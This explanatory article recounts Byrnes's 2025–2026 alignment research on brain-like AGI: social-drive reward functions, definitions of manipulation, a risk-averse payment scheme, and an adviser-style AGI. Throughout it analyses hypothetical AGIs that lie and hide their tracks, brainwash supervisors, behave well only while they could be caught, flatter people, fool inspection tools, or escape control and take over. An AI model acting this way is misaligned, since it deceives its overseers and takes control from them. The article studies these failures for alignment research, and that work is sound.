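A person in that position would keep thinking and keep consulting their social instincts until they knew how they felt. An AGI without such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts to replace the confused old one and feel nothing about them.

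Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, we imagine it and notice whether it seems good to us. The concept therefore seems to extend smoothly to new cases, but our own reward function is producing those judgments.

Engineers often stop training a model early so that it doesn't learn the quirks of its data. Byrnes doubts this would help here, because it works only if the AI learns the right thing first. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since people visibly get annoyed when they notice a deception.

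A pause would have to be selective, like the one that protects compassion when nobody else is present. An AGI might also arrange a pause for itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires. Its developers would welcome this if its desires were good at the time, but they would have no easy way to correct bad ones.

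Thinking about the dilemma led him to see his two plans as points on one spectrum, with Plan Type 1 at the extreme where developers allow the least correction. This didn't help much, and he writes in the review, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

One reader liked the distinction but noted that the words "under" and "over" suggest an ideal point between them, when an AGI could easily have both problems at once. Others thought Byrnes underrated how well existing AIs apply human moral judgement to new situations. One of them would rather the world be ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, an LLM from Anthropic, than by a randomly selected human. This reader argued that much of the morality that matters comes from culture and reasoning, not from instinct alone, because hardly anyone objected to slavery until the 18th century, even people who saw slaves suffer every day.

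Byrnes replied that today's LLMs are basically fine because they imitate people, but that he expects AGI to come from a kind of learning that doesn't involve imitating them. He also thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that every moral movement draws on some innate motive, such as compassion or indignation. But he conceded that he might have been thinking "kinda wrong" about why concepts seem to extend so smoothly, and said he might write a follow-up. The reader's examples are evidence that an AI can apply moral concepts sensibly without a human reward function, but they don't show that its desires would survive years of further learning, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

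Another reader suggested that developers should treat the reward function as a starting point and teach an AGI values in conversation, as parents teach children. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters but thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function. He added that identical twins who grow up with different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as those who grow up together. That is evidence against lasting effects of parenting on people, who already have human drives, but it can't show how much teaching would affect an AGI with different drives.

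### Two plans with severe problems

At the end of the year, Byrnes thought both plans had severe problems, which might or might not be solvable, and he had no better ideas.

Byrnes's main worry about Plan Type 1 is that a planted desire won't keep its meaning as the AGI continues to learn and encounters unprecedented situations. It also unnerves him that such an AGI would have a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

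Under Plan Type 2, developers would give the AGI a reward function inspired by human social instincts. Byrnes's biggest worry about this plan is that those instincts may have good effects only under human conditions, which include thinking at human speed and living in a society where other people can resist you. An AGI might need similar conditions for as long as it runs, not just during training, and he doubts that developers could provide them. A reader had raised part of this problem in 2022 by asking how many people would behave well if nobody could punish them.

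He still sees humans as evidence that Plan Type 2 could work. He argues that if people can build a civilisation that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we do. But if his worry is right, "sufficiently human-like" would have to include human speed and human limits on power, and an AGI with those limits would lack much of what makes AGI attractive to developers. He also says in the review that he doesn't yet know what would actually happen if someone gave an AGI human-like social instincts.

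He also wrote two posts called "Foom & Doom", on how suddenly AGI might arrive and why alignment is hard, to understand why many alignment researchers are more optimistic than he is. He abandoned a third, on a world with many competing AGIs. He spent a week on the genetics of personality, which he says was unexpectedly useful. He argued at length about the economics of superintelligence with the economist Matt Clancy and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, and seems to have persuaded neither. For outreach, he gave two podcast interviews, revised his standard talk and started a newsletter.

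For 2026, as for 2025, he planned to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, or prove that it has no solution, or at least make progress towards one or the other. A solution would include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and an explanation of which parts developers could test in advance and how. It would also have to fit into a sensible and ethical strategy for the wider world. He wanted to start by asking what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do, and how an AGI's desires could survive continual learning. He thought the second question might lead him to the foundations of ethics.

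Proving that no solution exists would be very hard. Byrnes's arguments against particular reward functions are informal, and a proof would also have to cover types that nobody has thought of yet. Pseudocode for a reward function is a more practical goal, because others could check it for ways an AGI might exploit it.

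## 2026: what an AI with human-like social drives might do

At the end of 2025, Byrnes still didn't know what an AGI would do if someone gave it human-like social instincts. He spent about four months of 2026 on that question. He posted two shorter pieces from this work on 18 March and 11 May, then published most of his answer on 8 July in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The notes are long and openly unfinished, and in much of them he argues with himself, as both an optimist and a pessimist.

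### The scenario he assumes

Byrnes imagines that programmers have worked out how the cortex produces human intelligence and ask him what reward function, training setup and tests to use. Their AGI is already powerful, and they could easily make it far more powerful. It is also ruthless, and will lie, cheat and cover its tracks to get reward. Byrnes assumes, optimistically, that the programmers know this and want to fix it.

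They have a year or two at most, and quite possibly only months, before other groups have their own AGI. One reason is that most groups Byrnes sees as working towards brain-like AGI, including his employer Astera, are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. He also assumes training a brain-like AGI takes far less computing power than most people imagine, so governments would find it very hard to track who is doing it. In this scenario, campaigns to pause AI have already failed, and so have alternatives such as copying human brains into computers.

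Byrnes thinks this would probably end in human extinction. He says he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed". His conclusions depend heavily on the short deadline. If ten years separated the first brain-like AGI from the first one that could take over the world, some of the plans he rejects would be worth reconsidering.

### Sympathy alone, and what pride might add

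Byrnes derives four social rewards from his proposed brain circuit, but he would give an AGI only two of them, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Programmers could remove the other two by fixing the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He thinks an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the circuit uses one's own emotions to recognise other people's, so removing spite altogether might damage it. The AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

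Sympathy Reward by itself would make an AGI want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. This goal is consequentialist, meaning that only the results of an action matter. A powerful AGI with no other motive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes doesn't think this is the worst possible future, but he wants one in which people can go on living normal lives or turn into something much stranger, as they prefer.

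He argues that Approval Reward works against this in humans by making people take pride in traits such as being honest or respecting what others want. Someone with that pride has a reason not to drug their neighbours, even if the neighbours would enjoy it.

Byrnes also considers whether developers could keep a ruthless AGI and ask it for something useful, such as a plan for aligning superintelligence. If its goal is that people are pleased with the answer now, it will give them a plan that sounds good, and experts disagree about alignment so often that some of them can clearly be convinced by a bad plan. If its goal is that people are pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over the world and brainwash them. He concludes that the AGI has to be sincerely honest to some degree, and pride is the only source of such honesty he knows of.

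He had explained how pride could do this in March, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The post takes up an idea from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted AIs to do only what their supervisors would approve of. (IDA is Christiano's method for building such AIs, which Byrnes doesn't think would work very well.) Another researcher, Abram Demski, had shown that a lot depends on when the approval happens. Suppose an AI is considering a plan to brainwash its supervisor:

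- If the AI asks how the supervisor will rate the plan afterwards, the answer is "very highly", because by then the supervisor has been brainwashed.
- If the AI asks what the supervisor thinks of the plan now, the answer is "that's appalling", and the AI drops it.

An AI that always asked the second question would have no reason to manipulate anyone. But it might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, too many for a real supervisor, so it would need a learned imitation of one. The imitation might differ from the real person in ways that matter. It would also be limited to the real person's knowledge, so it couldn't judge a plan that relied on undiscovered physics.

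Byrnes thinks people already do something like this. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by pretending to be honest. But when he considers doing this, he imagines what Hugh would think of the trick, and the plan immediately feels bad. The imagined person doesn't need to be a living one, since people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they couldn't deceive.

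One reader objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge who drifts away from what is good. The reader also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was driven mainly by imagined approval rather than the approval of real colleagues. Byrnes answered that he doesn't care what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act on their principles when they expect everyone they care about to despise them for it, then brains can work that way, and he can try to find out how. That is a fair answer for someone looking for mechanisms, but it doesn't address the drift. Byrnes himself said that the post contained no plan.

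### Why he can't just forbid manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes looked for a definition of manipulation that programmers could use if they instead gave the AGI a rule against manipulating people. He didn't find one, and he had the same trouble with empowerment and corrigibility. An AGI is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its supervisors and lets them correct it or switch it off.

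Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken idea of free will. If Bob lies to Alice about what a button does and she presses it, we attribute the action to Bob's will instead of hers. We treat each will as having no prior cause, though everything a person wants has causes. The better an AGI could predict people, the less sense it would make to distinguish influences that respect their will from those that override it. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AGI that was good at changing minds could do the same, and see its own influence as merely helpful advice.

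Byrnes goes through the definitions other researchers have tried. Max Harms, for example, suggested a stopgap that penalises an AI for any change in people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information can change what a person wants, though he later added that he might have overstated this. Another option is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. He prefers this, but he thinks an AGI's most important job is to explain new and unintuitive things, and that it can't do this well unless it cares whether people understand.

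A reader argued that a good definition must exist even if nobody has found it. The reader reasoned that a general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. It would never get anything done if the parts of its mind working on the small problems kept interfering with each other, so it must have some natural way of preventing this. Byrnes replied with the example of someone drying a wet sweater before going out. They avoid the highest heat, which would shrink the sweater, because they still have in mind that they want to look nice. The reader pointed out that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice later and learn from it.

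The reader admitted that the argument doesn't supply the definition. The argument also has a gap that seems hard to close. The parts of one mind have a reason to respect each other because they serve the same goals, but an AGI's goals might not include ours.

### Three ways it could go wrong

In the notes, Byrnes imagines copying more or less directly Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a powerful AGI and discusses three possible failures at length.

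**The AGI cares about the wrong things.** Byrnes was already worried in 2022 that an AGI might feel nothing for people, or too much for teddy bears. Better detectors for faces and voices would help, but they are only a starting point, because what people care about also depends on their culture. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed their idols. If culture can change what people care about this much while their detectors stay the same, good detectors alone won't determine what an AGI cares about.

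Byrnes's gut feeling is that an AGI should care specifically about people, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He says most people want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. That qualification leaves out most of the hard cases, since treating farm animals better usually requires some sacrifice. A reader raised a different problem, that an AGI's concern might fade with distance. It could care a great deal about its own country and very little about everyone else.

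**The AGI behaves well only while someone might catch it.** Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem. His pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly seek prestige. A superintelligence with that motive would brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. The pessimist then notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, and he can picture this because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would discover, so nothing would stop it from lying.

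The optimist answers that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught. The pessimist says pride needs occasional contact with people who can push back, and that people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that if humans do need such contact, perhaps programmers could find out why and build an AGI that doesn't need it.

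Byrnes is swayed most by a closer look at his own feelings. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he's right, even if he knows they will think less of him. So he thinks he is protecting his self-image as honest and correct, rather than his reputation. He concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that an AGI wouldn't develop them automatically.

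This is weak evidence for such an important claim. Lee is one favourable example, and Byrnes acknowledges that Lee didn't have absolute power. One reader also suspected that the pleasure of being right includes some expectation that others will eventually agree. If so, Byrnes's willingness to annoy people might still depend on expecting their approval later.

**The AGI's goals weaken its virtues.** Byrnes first described this worry in May. Suppose an AGI wants a universe full of hedonium but also wants to follow society's norms. It might never break a norm, yet gradually and even unintentionally shift the norms until they permit hedonium. Pride and respect for norms seemed to him "squishy and slippery" compared with a definite goal, especially since they depend on human opinions that the AGI can influence.

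By July he had become less pessimistic. His optimist says that an AGI with good values would notice the pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead to protect what it cares about. The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, because the AGI's virtues were supposed to be safe by not aiming at future results, but now the AGI has to plan for the future. The optimist answers that a person can care about how their whole life story goes, and that this story can include both being kind today and helping to bring about a good future.

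The optimist also argues that if Sympathy Reward is overwhelmingly strong, the AGI will pursue bliss at any cost, and if it is vanishingly weak, it will have no effect, so somewhere in between it should matter without overriding everything else. The pessimist says this isn't airtight. The worry was about slow erosion, so a strength that is safe for ten years might not be safe for a thousand. Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he still considers it a way the plan could fail, and he doesn't know what the right balance would be.

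### Two routes to pride in a virtue

If an AGI stays honest out of pride, its developers need to control what it takes pride in. Byrnes describes two routes, using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think wine is great. When he talks about wine, they are pleased with him, which he finds rewarding. Soon he feels good just imagining their approval, and knowing about wine becomes part of how he sees himself.

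On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets someone else who is passionate about it, the person seems exciting too, and he starts to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him want to be someone they would admire, so he takes pride in his knowledge of wine. Byrnes suspects that a kind of cross-talk between thinking about one's own feelings and thinking about other people's also leads to the same result. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. The difference matters for AI because a smart AGI would soon correct a mistaken belief, but cross-talk might last.

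Byrnes argues that the desire-first route could help with alignment, even though an AGI that already wants something good hardly needs to be proud of it, because a desire with no moral content can grow into a virtue. He hates being confused and loves understanding things, and he thinks this is how he came to be scrupulous about honesty and eager to explain what he has figured out. Any capable AGI will avoid confusion, because confusion gets in the way of its goals. The useful part for alignment is the pride in being honest and clear with other people.

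He objects to the person-first route because developers could choose whose approval the AGI wants but not how it tries to get it. Suppose they choose Hugh. Only some of the occasions when Hugh approves will involve real honesty, but all of them will involve Hugh expressing approval, so the AGI would probably learn to seek his expressions of approval. As he had argued in 2025, it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

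In Byrnes's example from March, Alex already admired Hugh for the right reason, and the thought of Hugh kept him from cheating. But by July, Byrnes thought an AGI trained on Hugh's approval might well end up with an ordinary drive for status and cheat to satisfy it.

Byrnes admits that he may like the desire-first route partly because it would give an AGI part of his own temperament. He attributes this less to narcissism than to the comfort of familiarity. Apart from his own tastes, he argues that many of the people doing good work on AI safety share this trait, and that copying a human trait lets researchers use human experience to predict what might go wrong.

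Building such an AGI would still be complicated. It would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could recognise. Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label these concepts inside a trained AGI, but he isn't sure the desire-first route would work in an AGI that didn't feel human-like emotions itself. The AGI could develop sympathy by watching lots of YouTube, but to learn to want approval it would also need conversations with real people, because nobody in the videos would be reacting to it. Byrnes says that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would propose such a convoluted scheme. His pessimist finds this terrifying, while his optimist hopes that the scheme is a special case of something simpler that nobody has noticed yet.

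### An adviser who tells people unwelcome things

After working forwards from human instincts, Byrnes works backwards from what an AGI would have to do. He sets three constraints:

- **Technical:** developers must be able to give the AGI the motivation in question, and it must last.
- **Strategic:** the AGI must help to end the danger from other people's superintelligence within months. If the first AGI safely cures cancer, Byrnes will be pleased, but he will then ask what the second company's AGI is doing, and the third's.
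- **Social:** people must be willing to carry out the plan. He expects most of the people building brain-like AGI to dismiss the risk of extinction, as many in the field do now.

Byrnes's favourite candidate is what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change anything, and it would think perhaps 100 times faster than a person. It would try to work out how the world could survive superintelligence and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He notes that this is his own job. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem even worse.

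| What the AGI wants | Technical | Strategic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find the truth and tell people | A vague path exists | Weak: people may not listen | Strong |
| To solve one contained engineering problem | No easier | He knows of no problem that would be enough | Anything drastic or illegal would be rejected |
| To end the danger by itself | Harder | Strong | Developers might agree to it |
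| To help people with whatever they are doing | Harder | Weak: few people are working on the danger | No separate verdict |

People in Byrnes's professional circles sometimes suggest copying human brains into computers as a contained problem for the AGI. Byrnes objects that in his scenario nobody has the necessary scans. The AGI would have to invent something like injectable robots that could map trillions of synapses, and it would have a couple of years at best. If copying brains turned out to be a good idea, the truth-seeking AGI could recommend it anyway.

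Byrnes thinks an AGI that acted by itself would almost certainly escape human control and rule the world, perhaps as a benevolent dictator that later gave up power. He gives this plan some credit for being acceptable to developers, who could support "an AGI that wants a great future" without expecting it to take over. But they would be agreeing to something quite different from what Byrnes believes they would get, so their support might get the AGI built but would do little to make the plan ethical.

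An AGI that took pride in ordinary helpfulness would have a subtler problem. It would tend to flatter people, because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree. If developers made it proud of pressing the point instead, they would be back to the truth-seeking AGI.

That AGI could fail in several ways. Perhaps the most likely is that it gives good advice and nobody takes it, because Byrnes expects that protecting the world will require something drastic that people will badly want to avoid. The AGI might earn their trust by making accurate forecasts or doing impressive mathematics. It might also be extremely persuasive, but then people would be in trouble if it was wrong or dishonest. The AGI also has to care about the future enough to work on what matters, but not so much that it escapes and takes charge. Byrnes thinks some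 humans manage this balance, so an AGI might too.

A reader asked how such an AGI would choose which truths to look for, and suspected that people make this choice based on status. Byrnes replied that it should have long-term goals, like wanting the future to go well, as long as it also enjoys figuring things out and has principles it is proud of.

Byrnes usually criticises plans to have AIs do alignment research. He makes an exception here because the AGI he proposes would think mostly about how to defend the world, and humans would have to basically solve alignment before building it.

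### Paying an AI not to rebel

The longest debate under the notes was about a plan that Byrnes hadn't considered. A reader recommended *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, which suggests training AIs to prefer a small, likely payment to a gamble on enormous wealth. People could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. In the report's main example, the value the AI places on a wealth of w dollars is:

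u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This can never exceed 1, so even owning the universe is worth only 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which is true once x reaches about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe. The reader argued that this approach avoids most of the technical difficulties, because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately and would make an AI safer whatever else it wanted.

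Byrnes asked what a company with such an AI should do if a rival was about to release a dangerous superintelligence. It could ask the AI for a defence plan, but it couldn't tell a good plan from one that merely sounded good. It couldn't wait to see whether the plan worked and then pay, either, because if the plan failed everyone would be dead. He gave the AI three options. The values in this table come from applying the report's formula to his example, with a payment of $500 and a 60 percent chance that people accept honest advice:

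| Option | What happens | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% chance of ruling the universe, otherwise nothing | 0.50 |
| Give pleasing but useless advice | Certain $500 now, then the rival's AI destroys everything | 0.99 |
| Give honest advice | 60% chance of $500 and survival, otherwise nothing | about 0.60 |

The AI flatters people rather than rebelling or being honest. Byrnes argues that its preference for a safe $500 keeps it from doing either, so training it to be more cautious can't fix one problem without making the other worse. If people were less than 50 percent likely to accept honest advice, even rebellion would be better for the AI than honesty.

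MacAskill and Thornley's own condition supports Byrnes. They write that payment can produce good work on tasks that are hard to check only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to either rebel successfully or be paid for bad work. In Byrnes's example, the AI is certain to be paid for bad work. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests meeting the condition through audits, debates between AIs and delayed payment, but Byrnes's example leaves no time to delay payment, and he doubts that people could reliably judge the plans.

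The reader conceded that Byrnes had "genuinely found a flaw", but proposed getting round it by letting the AI carry out its plans without people checking them first. Honest work would then always be accepted, and the AI would prevent dangerous rivals for its own sake. If it also controlled its own bank account, it could be surer of getting paid than of winning a rebellion. Byrnes answered that this amounts to opening the prison doors. An AI that can act freely doesn't need to rebel, and what happened to people would depend on what it wanted. The reader replied that the AI's attitude to risk wouldn't change as it got richer, so only the probabilities of getting paid and of winning a rebellion matter, and giving it more control makes payment more certain.

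Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange for the scenario he assumes. A risk-averse AI may be content with a small, certain income, but once it can take almost anything without risk, its caution no longer gives it a reason to leave the rest to humans. The report makes a more limited claim than the reader did. It says that extremely powerful AIs might be confident enough to rebel, but that people can hope to make deals first with weaker ones that help to align their successors. That seems useful if the weaker AIs are around long enough to do the work, but Byrnes assumes they won't be.

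### A correction and the next project

In the notes, Byrnes also corrects a conclusion he had drawn from his 2025 work on whether developers should keep updating an AGI's desires. He had come to associate pausing the updates, which he calls under-sculpting, with being less ruthless, and he now thinks this was a mistake. In his story about Omega and the distant aliens, he refuses to press the button because his reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing the updates doesn't create that response, so developers can't make an AGI kind just by pausing them at the right time. By itself, he says, pausing produces things like phobias and caution. He still thinks the argument in the original post is correct.

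He also describes a related dilemma about values. If developers lock in a belief such as "torture is bad", they prevent moral growth and build something that could break as the AGI's understanding changes. If they don't, they can't predict what it will want later. He had kept rejecting plans because of one side of the dilemma, then rejecting their replacements because of the other, and this had started to feel like proof that no solution exists. He decided he had to accept one side because humanity would face the same choice even if AGI were impossible. He now mostly favours letting the AGI keep updating its values, as people do, and trusting it to look after the ones it considers important. An AGI that only gives advice would delay some of the problems because it wouldn't be introducing radical new technology, though thinking hard about philosophy might be enough to unsettle its values.

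Byrnes says all of this is "very very far short" of the detailed plan he wants, which would list its assumptions, include a way to test each one, and add extra protection against outcomes that involve enormous suffering. He chose to compare his theory of social drives with the research on human personality next. He had once thought this was just a fun project, but if some people are helping with the problem of AGI and others are making it worse, he needs to know why they turned out differently. He believes much of the difference comes from genes that make particular drives stronger or weaker. These genes would be the closest human equivalent to the settings in an AGI's source code.

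The project returns to the science Byrnes called for in 2022, which would use a person's innate drives and experience to predict what they want as an adult. Personality research could show what happens when a drive is somewhat stronger or weaker than usual, but it can't show as much about an AGI with no spite at all or a love of truth beyond the human range. A reader who had looked into the subject warned that Byrnes might find nothing, because research connecting personality to genes or the brain is sparse and scattered. The reader still thought it was the most promising direction.

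## The December 2026 review and the plans for 2027

Byrnes published his fourth review, the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, on 4 December 2026, five months after the notes on social drives. He copied the background section from the year before, with what he calls minor updates. One update points to "Foom & Doom 1", his 2025 post on why he expects a very fast "takeoff" (the step from AGI to superintelligence) that ends with a single superintelligence and no rivals. He had listed that post among the year's results in his 2025 review. Writing it had made him more confident that one AI would become dominant. This was partly why he dropped the planned post about many competing AGIs, which he now thought was probably moot.

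The fast takeoff he expects makes his work more urgent but less likely to be used. Developers looking for a better reward function would have little time to search the literature and even less to do new research, so the ideas need to exist beforehand. But developers would also be less likely to notice in time that they needed a better reward function.

### A joke about interventions that help

Byrnes also added a second epigraph, adapted from a meme by the forum user Linch about the television comedy *The Good Place*. Jason, one of the characters, hears that he can get mythical animals and thinks he might get a "robustly positive AI x-risk intervention", roughly one that would reduce existential risk (x-risk) from AI under a wide range of assumptions. Eleanor tells him that those are real. "That's the spirit, Eleanor," he answers. "They're real to me too." The phrase replaces the name of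 a real animal that Jason thinks is mythical.

The joke fits his 2025 footnote about safety researchers who consider each other's projects harmful. He admitted there that his colleagues probably think this about him too, but added that he is correct and they aren't "(nervous laughter)". A reader commented that they didn't think Byrnes was making things worse, but would understand if he thought the reader was. Byrnes's gut reaction was to cheer the reader on, but he suspected this was tribal loyalty. His considered opinion was "beats me", because the reader's work was outside his area.

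Byrnes's own project would be hard to call robustly positive. With a half-successful theory of social instincts, developers might build an AGI they would otherwise have been afraid to build. When Byrnes considered in 2025 whether AGIs would be conscious and might succeed humanity as a species, he tentatively preferred Plan Type 2, the one based on human social instincts. An AGI with something like human feelings might be a better successor than one without them, but it might also be able to suffer.

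Another reader of the 2025 review suggested a third type of plan. Researchers would find a way to prove what goals certain small neural networks have, then train those networks to check and correct the goals of larger systems. Developers would have to build these "safety workers" into an AGI from the start and give them some advantage over the rest of it. Proof of their goals might make the safety workers more trustworthy, but they would still have to recognise bad goals in the rest of the AGI. In a brain-like AGI, they would face the same difficulties that Byrnes sees for interpretability.

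Byrnes thinks a project can be worth trying even if it isn't safe under every assumption, because he considers the situation bad already. He describes some colleagues as much more optimistic than he is because they give humanity at least a 50 percent chance of surviving superintelligence. He gives no percentage of his own, but compares the situation to the point three-quarters of the way through a film when the hero has lost all his powers and the audience can't imagine how the writers will get him out of it.

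### The posts of 2026

Byrnes published 19 posts in the first eight months of 2026. In February he wrote about why people should expect a ruthless superintelligence and whether AGI safety could learn from high-reliability engineering. He also published a short, "highly contingent" defence of training in which a tool that inspects an AI's internal workings helps determine its training signal. An AI trained this way may learn to fool the tool, but the brain circuit he proposes works similarly. It reads the cortex's concepts of feelings and uses them to compute reward.

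Between March and July, Byrnes published three posts on approval, manipulation and human-like social drives in AGI. Between 20 and 27 July he published four more, on what he means by AGI, whether autonomous AIs will run almost all companies, where LLMs get their abilities, and the dangers of building AGI with reinforcement learning and search. In August he published another post on LLMs, about how different training objectives could lead to different kinds of misalignment.

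The July notes on social drives, which contain most of his answer to the year's main question, take about 42 minutes to read. By mid-September they had 74 points from readers' votes and 17 comments. The August post on LLMs takes six minutes and had 382 points and 31 comments. Readers do engage with his main project, as the 74 comments on his May post about manipulation show. But the July notes are long, unfinished and full of ideas from earlier posts, so fewer people are likely to work through them.

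This matters because Byrnes depends on other people to find his mistakes. A post that few people discuss gets less checking, though votes don't show whether its argument is right. He has two other ways to check his work, but neither replaces a reader who knows the subject and starts from different assumptions. He writes dialogues in which he argues both sides, a method he adopted in 2025 for problems he was stuck on and used again in the July notes. In 2025 he also began showing almost all his complete drafts to LLMs. He said their advice was usually bad but occasionally useful, and that he didn't think through new research with them.

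### Personality and anger

Byrnes had some background for the personality project he announced in July. He had spent a week on heritability in early 2025, starting from Eric Turkheimer's *Understanding the Nature-Nurture Debate*, which he read out of curiosity over the winter break. He published six more posts between the announcement and the end of August, none with "personality" in the title, and by September he had made more progress on anger.

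The personality project could test his proposed circuit with existing data. If people with unusually low physiological arousal had weak sympathy but a normal wish for approval, that would be evidence against the theory, in which arousal sets the strength of both. A low correlation between sympathy and the wish for approval in the general population would be much weaker evidence, because Byrnes already expects the two to vary somewhat independently.

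Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret. Personality questionnaires describe adults, whose wishes depend on their experiences as well as their innate drives. Twin studies can estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people, but not how genes produce those differences. For example, a gene that makes a child timid might lead to fewer friendships, and so affect how much the adult wants approval, without changing the circuit for social reward. To learn something useful for designing an AGI's reward function, Byrnes would have to separate indirect effects like this from differences in the drives themselves.

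## The assumption that language models will stall before AGI

Byrnes's work on personality and social drives matters for AI safety mainly if developers build an AI that gets its desires from a reward function. Today's leading AIs are LLMs, which learn much of their behaviour from human text. In his reviews for 2024 and 2025, Byrnes guesses that progress from LLM training will level off before it produces AGI, but concedes that it hasn't yet.

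In the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes calls the cortex's learning algorithm "different from and more powerful than LLMs", the same words he used the year before. This claim compares two algorithms and doesn't by itself imply that LLMs will level off. Even if the cortex's algorithm is better at learning, LLMs could reach AGI first because companies spend so much more on them.

Byrnes's argument for preparing for several kinds of AGI, which he calls the diplomatic one, doesn't depend on the forecast that language models will stall before AGI. Someone who gives brain-like AGI only a 10 percent chance of coming first can accept the argument and still want Byrnes to continue his research, because hardly anyone else is preparing for that kind of AGI. But the forecast explains why he has spent most of his working life on the problem, and he has defended the forecast in several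 posts.

### A new kind of AI from a small team

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from a scenario common a decade or two ago, especially in Yudkowsky's writing, in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to become superintelligent, and he thinks many LLM researchers dismiss such scenarios because they do expect it. He complains that these researchers grant that a very different kind of AI is possible, then answer every other question about the future as if it weren't coming.

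One objection is that if a much more powerful kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier, but he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. They are weak evidence about AI, though, because AI research receives billions of dollars a year and suitcase design did not.

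One critic replied that the disagreement about takeoff speed doesn't depend much on LLMs. The critic didn't feel strongly that LLMs would scale to superintelligence, but expected the last stretch to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. So even if Byrnes is right that LLMs will stall, it doesn't follow that takeoff will be as fast as he expects.

### Where an LLM's abilities come from

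In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says that when an LLM does something skilful, the reason it did that particular thing is 99 percent "because a person would have written this in a similar situation". For a brain-like AGI, the reason would be 99 percent "because this is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out", and what it wants would come from its past and present rewards.

Byrnes thinks the difference between LLMs and people starts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of an LLM's training. If the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this direct conversion of observation into behaviour a "magical transmutation". Nothing like this happens in people, since hearing a sentence doesn't move the listener's mouth. People imitate others because they want to. They may try skateboarding if someone they admire takes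 it up, but become less likely to if someone they despise does.

Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, argues that imitation therefore no longer fully describes how models learn, because they also learn from their own exploration. The model generates attempts at a task, and training makes the words in successful attempts more likely, even if no person ever wrote them in that order.

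Byrnes agrees that this happens, but thinks it contributes little compared with pretraining. He illustrates the point with a difficult mathematical proof, using numbers he describes as somewhat made up:

| Stage of training | Chance that the model writes a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable results | 30% |

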